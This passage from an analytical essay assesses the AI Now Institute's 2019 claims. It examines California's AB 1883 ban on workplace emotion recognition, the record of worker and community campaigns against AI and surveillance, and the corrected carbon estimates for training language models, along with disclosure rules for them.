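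The safety clause is the hardest part to interpret. It allows an employer to use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reads this narrowly, as permission for tools that do neither of the things the ban forbids. But an earlier draft expressly barred safety tools from inferring emotions or using neural data, and legislators deleted those words. The word "otherwise" also suggests that safety is a separate ground for allowing a tool.

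The choice between these readings affects products such as SmartCap, a headband that measures miners' brainwaves to detect fatigue. The act would let a California mine use it on the broad reading but not on the narrow one.

Employers that develop aircraft or work on national security, military, space or defence products are also exempt, but only where a surveillance tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

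An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 per violation, but the act doesn't say how to count violations. If a call centre analyzed the emotions of 200 employees who each took 40 calls a day, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if each employee counted as one violation, or $4 million a day if each call did. Courts can also award punitive damages and order an employer to stop.

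In the Senate Appropriations Committee, Bryan dropped workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors may enforce the act, whereas an earlier draft required the Commissioner to do so. AI Now had praised Illinois's biometric privacy law because it lets individuals sue, so dropping that right was a significant loss by the institute's standards. One sentence of the enacted text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty, and lawyers may try to use it.

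### Objections from cities and employers

Cities, counties and business groups opposed the broader version of the bill that legislators considered in April 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1883* (2026) sets out their arguments. The League of California Cities and its allies feared that courts would read the bill as banning security cameras, key fobs and programs such as Slack, because these passively collect information about workers. They also said some of the technologies "conjure images from science fiction".

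Business groups listed uses they considered legitimate, such as detecting shouts for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. They also wanted contractors removed.

The committee replied that recent amendments had dealt with many of the concerns about ordinary surveillance tools, and that companies were already selling the products the cities called science fiction. Its examples included Affectiva, which combines facial analysis with measures such as heart rate and voice. Later amendments gave the opponents much of what they had asked for, and the final version no longer contained the clause about workers' legally protected activities, which had caused most of the cities' alarm.

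The committee called these practices "scientifically questionable" but left open whether the tools work. Supporters relied more on arguments about privacy and power. The union federation, for instance, pointed to a company that claimed it could build a "union vulnerability index" from surveys and other information about employees. These arguments are close to the institute's own about power at work, but the committee's analysis doesn't cite AI Now, and unions had their own reasons to want the law.

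### How the laws compare with recommendation 1

| Domain | Recommendation 1 | Illinois video-interview act | EU ban | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ban | Consent | Probably banned as a workplace use | Applicants not mentioned |
| Work | Ban in important decisions | Not covered | Banned, except for medical or safety purposes | Banned, with an unclear safety clause |
| Education | Ban in judging student performance | Not covered | Banned, with the same exceptions | Covers school staff, not students |
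| Insurance | Ban in setting prices | Not covered | Covers insurers' staff, not customers | Covers insurers' staff, not customers |
| Health | Ban in assessing pain | Not covered | Covers hospital staff, not patients | Covers hospital staff, not patients |
| Policing | Not among the examples | Not covered | Covers police staff, not suspects | Covers police staff, not suspects |

AI Now's proposed ban depended on the decision at stake, whereas the European and Californian laws depend on where, or on whom, someone uses affect recognition. Both laws are stricter than recommendation 1 in one respect, because they forbid an employer to infer a worker's emotions even if no promotion or dismissal depends on the result.

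The two bans are also much narrower, because neither protects insurance customers or patients. Leaving out insurance is harder to justify than leaving out health care, because an insurer's interests conflict with its customer's.

### The market and current uses

AI Now's report quoted a forecast that the affect recognition market would exceed $90 billion by 2024, according to Biometric Update's *AI Now calls for ban on affect recognition*. The BBC reported that the institute thought the industry might already be worth $20 billion.

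Later forecasts vary widely. Mind Matters' *AI Prof Sounds Alarm* (2021) gives $37 billion by 2026, and Sharma cites a prediction of more than $70 billion by 2030. HR Dive gives an estimate of only $9 billion by 2030, from a report cited by the consultancy Korn Ferry. That is a tenth of what the AI Now report had led readers to expect by 2024. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion AI will not fix workplace* gives a forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032, about 50 times the figure Korn Ferry cited for 2030.

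Forecasters probably count different products, and none of these figures measures actual sales. The figures can't show whether the $90 billion forecast came true, or whether criticism slowed the industry.

Affect recognition remains common in call centres. In 2019 the BBC described Cogito's software as a way to help staff notice when customers were becoming distressed. By 2026 Verint was selling the software, and the California union federation described how MetLife and Humana had used it on the staff themselves. According to the federation, it checked whether workers sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions. If that description is accurate, AB 1883 would forbid the practice wherever the software infers how the worker feels.

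Burger King's "Patty" assistant, which runs in employees' headsets and detects phrases associated with friendliness, is a harder case. The company told the Associated Press that it was for coaching, not tracking individuals. A program that only counts how often an employee says "thank you" would probably remain legal in California because it infers no emotion, but Burger King would probably break the law if it used that count to score how friendly the employee felt.

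## Were the claims about pushback, worker organizing and climate right?

Crawford and colleagues credited groups like the unions behind AB 1883 with restraining AI. In the wording that The Next Web quotes, such groups, not corporate ethics statements, were "primarily responsible for pressuring tech companies and governments to set guardrails". Read literally, this is almost true by definition, because an ethics statement doesn't pressure anyone. The claim worth testing is that pressure led to more restraint than the statements did. Crawford and colleagues also conceded that the roll-out of risky AI had "barely slowed down", so they were comparing two fairly small effects.

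### Four cases from 2019

The city bans are the best evidence for the claim. San Francisco passed the first ban on facial recognition in May 2019, after a campaign led by groups such as Media Justice. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed, according to MIT Technology Review's *In 2020, let's stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something*. In each city, residents campaigned and elected officials voted for a ban that the police and other departments had to obey. The bans didn't apply to private companies, though, and later ones didn't always last. New Orleans banned police use in 2020 and partly reversed the ban in 2022.

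The Brooklyn tenants from the October symposium lived at Atlantic Plaza Towers. Two leaders of their association, Tranae Moran and Fabian Rogers, worked with Mona Patel of Brooklyn Legal Aid to oppose the landlord's plan for a facial recognition entry system. The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. The AI Now Institute said their work was also informing federal legislation. The bill would have restricted facial recognition in public housing, but it never came to a vote in that Congress.

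Google's ethics council is weaker evidence. Google announced the outside panel on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April. By then, more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. The employees had more power than the council, but the body they removed was only advisory, and Google did not replace it with any new limit on its AI.

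The fourth case has little to do with AI. Chef sold software for configuring servers, and in September 2019 a former employee, Seth Vargo, found out that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was a customer. He deleted code he had written that Chef's customers relied on. The company first defended the contract, then said it would not renew it. Vargo could pressure Chef because, unlike most objectors, he controlled something the company needed immediately.

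### How often campaigns succeed

To show that pressure works better than principles, Crawford and colleagues would have needed to look beyond cases of resistance to campaigns that failed and products that companies quietly dropped because of their own rules. Such internal decisions rarely become public, but Microsoft's president said in April 2019 that the company had refused to sell facial recognition to a California police force for its cars and body cameras. This is the company's own account, but the report was unlikely to include cases of this kind.

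Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) did include failures in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms, among them the one at Atlantic Plaza Towers. Owners had abandoned 24 of the systems, and 16 were still in use. We can't treat 60% as a success rate, because the researchers picked cases with plenty of public documentation and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer gave it up. PredPol, for example, sold predictive policing software to dozens of police departments, and only some of them stopped using it.

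The study is more useful on how campaigns win. Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice, and criticism that spread widely was more likely to get a quick response. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software that screened reports of child abuse. It decided to stop using it two weeks after an Associated Press story, which had also prompted questions from Senator Wyden. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but this took years. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours, and more than $40,000 on experts, to win a settlement for disabled people whose care budgets had been cut by an algorithm.

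Few owners explained why they abandoned the software. Those who did often mentioned harm, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that some also had financial reasons or faced pressure from shareholders. Most owners left the software's past decisions in place, so the people it had already rejected or accused gained little.

### Whether principles do anything

Research inside companies supports the institute's low opinion of ethics statements. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), based on interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development, found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes were "decoupled", meaning a company could adopt a policy without changing what it built. A policy brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI adds that ethics is hard to quantify and easy to put off when managers reward metrics.

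The brief also says that many organizations develop such policies in response to regulation and public backlash. That makes it hard to treat pressure and principles as competing approaches, because pressure often produces the principles. For example, Associated Press' *Real or artificial?* (2019) reports that Google dropped a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video after employees objected. During that dispute, in June 2018, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, long after the protests that had produced it ended.

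A written rule can still help people who are applying pressure. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft employees had by then been protesting against the company's Israeli military contracts for more than a year, and it had fired several of them. Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, but the company cited that rule to cut the unit off from some cloud and AI services only in September, after journalists had produced the evidence.

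The institute was broadly right that company statements do little without outside pressure. But it dismissed them too quickly, since campaigners can win an argument more easily when they can quote a company's own rule.

### Drivers and warehouse workers

Recommendation 6, on the right to contest algorithmic management, came out of disputes like one at Uber in 2019. According to the AI Now Institute, Uber cut drivers' pay without warning through an app update. Unlike employees with a union contract, who could have challenged the cut, the drivers had nobody to negotiate with, and Uber kept secret the software that set their pay.

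Amazon warehouse workers near Minneapolis had more success. Abdi Muse, who ran the Awood Center, a local workers' organization, helped them get the company to negotiate and make concessions, which the institute called a first. In 2021 California passed AB 701, which put part of what such workers wanted into law. It requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and forbids quotas that stop them from taking meal or toilet breaks. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for violating the law, though Amazon disputed the fine.

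The institute's biggest example proved less durable. In October 2019 its founders called California's AB 5 an "enormous victory" for drivers because it required app-based companies to give them full employment protections. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies then spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that exempted their drivers. Nearly 59% of voters approved it in November 2020, and the state's supreme court upheld it in 2024. Drivers got some guarantees in return, including a minimum rate of pay for time spent on trips, but not for time spent waiting for one.

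Proposition 22 seriously weakens an optimistic reading of the pushback. The drivers had organized and won in the legislature, but the companies bypassed it with a ballot measure. In 2025 California passed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions while remaining contractors, so they may yet be able to bargain over how the app sets their pay. That law is closer to recommendation 6 than AB 5 was, since AB 5 changed the drivers' legal status but didn't address the software.

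### Engineers and office workers

Better-paid workers organized too. In 2019, 8,695 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company for a climate change plan. On 20 September, many of them joined a walkout across several technology companies, which the AI Now Institute called the first action of its kind. The strikers wanted zero emissions by 2030, no contracts with fossil fuel companies, and no use of technology to harm climate refugees.

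The day before the walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero emissions by 2040. Given the timing, the employees probably had some influence, although investors and customers were asking for similar things. Amazon's reported emissions were still about a third higher in 2024 than in 2019. The company fired two of the campaign's leaders in 2020 and settled with them in 2021, after labour-board officials found merit in their complaint.

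In November 2019, Google fired four employees who had been active in organizing. Some had looked into its dealings with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing documents outside their jobs. Recommendation 7 was meant for this situation. If engineers had a right to know who uses their work, looking up the customer would not be a reason to fire them.

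A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces workers' right to organize, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally monitoring and firing workers. At first it covered only one of the four, along with a fifth employee whom Google had fired in December. Such a complaint comes from the agency's prosecutors and is not a ruling.

Campaigns against immigration contracts have achieved less than one might expect from the Chef case. By October 2019 more than 2,000 students had pledged not to work for Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplied ICE. Palantir kept supplying ICE, and in 2025 the agency gave it another contract, worth about $30 million, for a system to track migrants and manage deportations. Palantir had built much of its business on government security work, so it had less to lose from criticism than Chef did, and it could hire people other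 than the students who had refused.

### The 600,000-pound model

The institute's climate argument relied on one number. In their October talk, the founders said that creating a single language model "can emit as much as 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide", or about 272 metric tons. They compared this with 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing. That is 4,800 pounds per flight, roughly one passenger's share of the aircraft's emissions.

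The number comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which estimated emissions of 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons), about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. But that estimate was for a neural architecture search, in which software trains many candidate designs to find a better one. Using the same method, the paper estimated that training one existing design, the larger version of a model called the Transformer, emitted 192 pounds (87 kilograms).

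The gap between the two numbers comes from how the researchers calculated them. Google's team had reported that its search took 979 million training steps. An ordinary training run took 300,000, so Strubell and colleagues in effect treated the search as about 3,260 full runs. At 84 hours per run on eight graphics processors, the total came to 274,120 hours. They multiplied this by the power the machines drew, added 58% for cooling and other overheads, and converted the electricity to emissions using the American average per unit of electricity.

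Most listeners would have thought the figure applied to ordinary models, even though the founders' word "creating" could just about include a search and "as much as" marks the number as an upper limit. The original paper's summary table adds to the confusion by listing the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) later showed that the estimate was far too high even for the search. The search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than the estimate. Google's team had tried out candidates on a small task and scaled up only the best, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size training throughout. This and smaller differences made their energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organization. Google's efficient chips and data centre account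 for the remaining factor of almost five.

The correction came mostly from Google employees, including David So, who had led the original search. They had an interest in reporting a low number, but they also had the records, and their arithmetic is correct. Running 200 chips at 208 watts each for 6.8 days, plus 10% for overheads, takes about 7.5 megawatt-hours.

Patterson and colleagues also published an estimate that supports the institute's case. They estimated that a single training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, emitted 552 metric tons, nearly twice the figure they had just corrected. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports, from developers' own disclosures, that later models emitted much more.

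| What the researchers counted | Metric tons of CO2 equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of the larger Transformer | 0.09 | Strubell and colleagues |
| All the experiments behind one research model | 36 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Google's architecture search, first estimate | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training GPT-3 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |
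| Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | Luccioni and colleagues |

The second row would have been a better choice for the institute in 2019. It comes from the logs of a real project, in which Strubell and her colleagues ran 4,789 training jobs over six months to develop one model. It supports the point that the final training run uses a small part of the energy needed to develop a model, and it doesn't depend on guessing what Google did.

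The institute was therefore wrong about the models of 2019 and right about where the largest ones were heading. Some experts at Google expected emissions from training to level off and then fall. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that better models, chips and data centres had cut the emissions from one training task 65-fold. The saving was real, but developers went on to train far larger models. Meta reported emissions of 11,390 metric tons from training the Llama 3 family, about 20 times the estimate for GPT-3.

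The founders also made a looser claim in the October talk, that the world's computing infrastructure emitted about as much carbon as aviation. That claim covers all computing, of which AI was then a small part. Patterson and colleagues calculated that training four of Google's large language models took less than 0.005% of the electricity Google used in 2019. They also pointed out that running models usually takes more energy than training them, and Nvidia estimated that running them made up 80% to 90% of the total workload. The institute based its argument on training runs, so it left out most of the electricity that models use.

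### Who has to disclose the climate cost now

The mistake over the 284 tons is a good argument for the mandatory disclosure in recommendation 5. Strubell and colleagues had to guess the energy used because Google hadn't reported it. For the same reason, Patterson and colleagues asked researchers to publish their own measurements.

Luccioni and colleagues checked 754 notable models released since 2010 and found that direct reporting of energy use or emissions became more common for a few years, peaking in 2022 at 10% of that year's models. It then fell as companies became more secretive about their products. In May 2025, 84% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service offering many companies' models, was handled by models whose developers had disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. Disclosure is also rare among small developers. According to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), fewer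 than 0.2% of the models on the sharing platform Hugging Face have a disclosed footprint, and some of the disclosed figures are wrong.

European law requires some disclosure. Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. Another EU law makes operators of larger data centres report their energy and water use, but the figures are for buildings rather than models. The United States has no federal equivalent. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule for listed companies in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. California requires large companies to report emissions from 2026, but only for the business as a whole, so a reader can't tell how much comes from AI.

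Some companies publish figures voluntarily. In 2025 Mistral, a French developer, reported emissions of 20,400 metric tons of CO2 equivalent from training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours and emitted 0.03 grams. Google lowered its emissions figure to account for the clean energy it buys. At the average American emissions rate for 2020 that Patterson and colleagues used, the same electricity would emit about 0.1 grams, or three times as much.

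The institute had foreseen this problem when it asked companies to report emissions separately from offsets. Luccioni and colleagues want regulators to go further and require figures based on the local grid, because clean-energy certificates can hide emissions much as offsets do.

Better figures matter more now than in 2019. Patterson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the feared explosion in data centres' energy use had not happened, citing research that found growth of only 6% since 2010. In 2025, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected the total to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. AI's share of today's total is harder to determine, because the companies that know it have no general duty to publish it.
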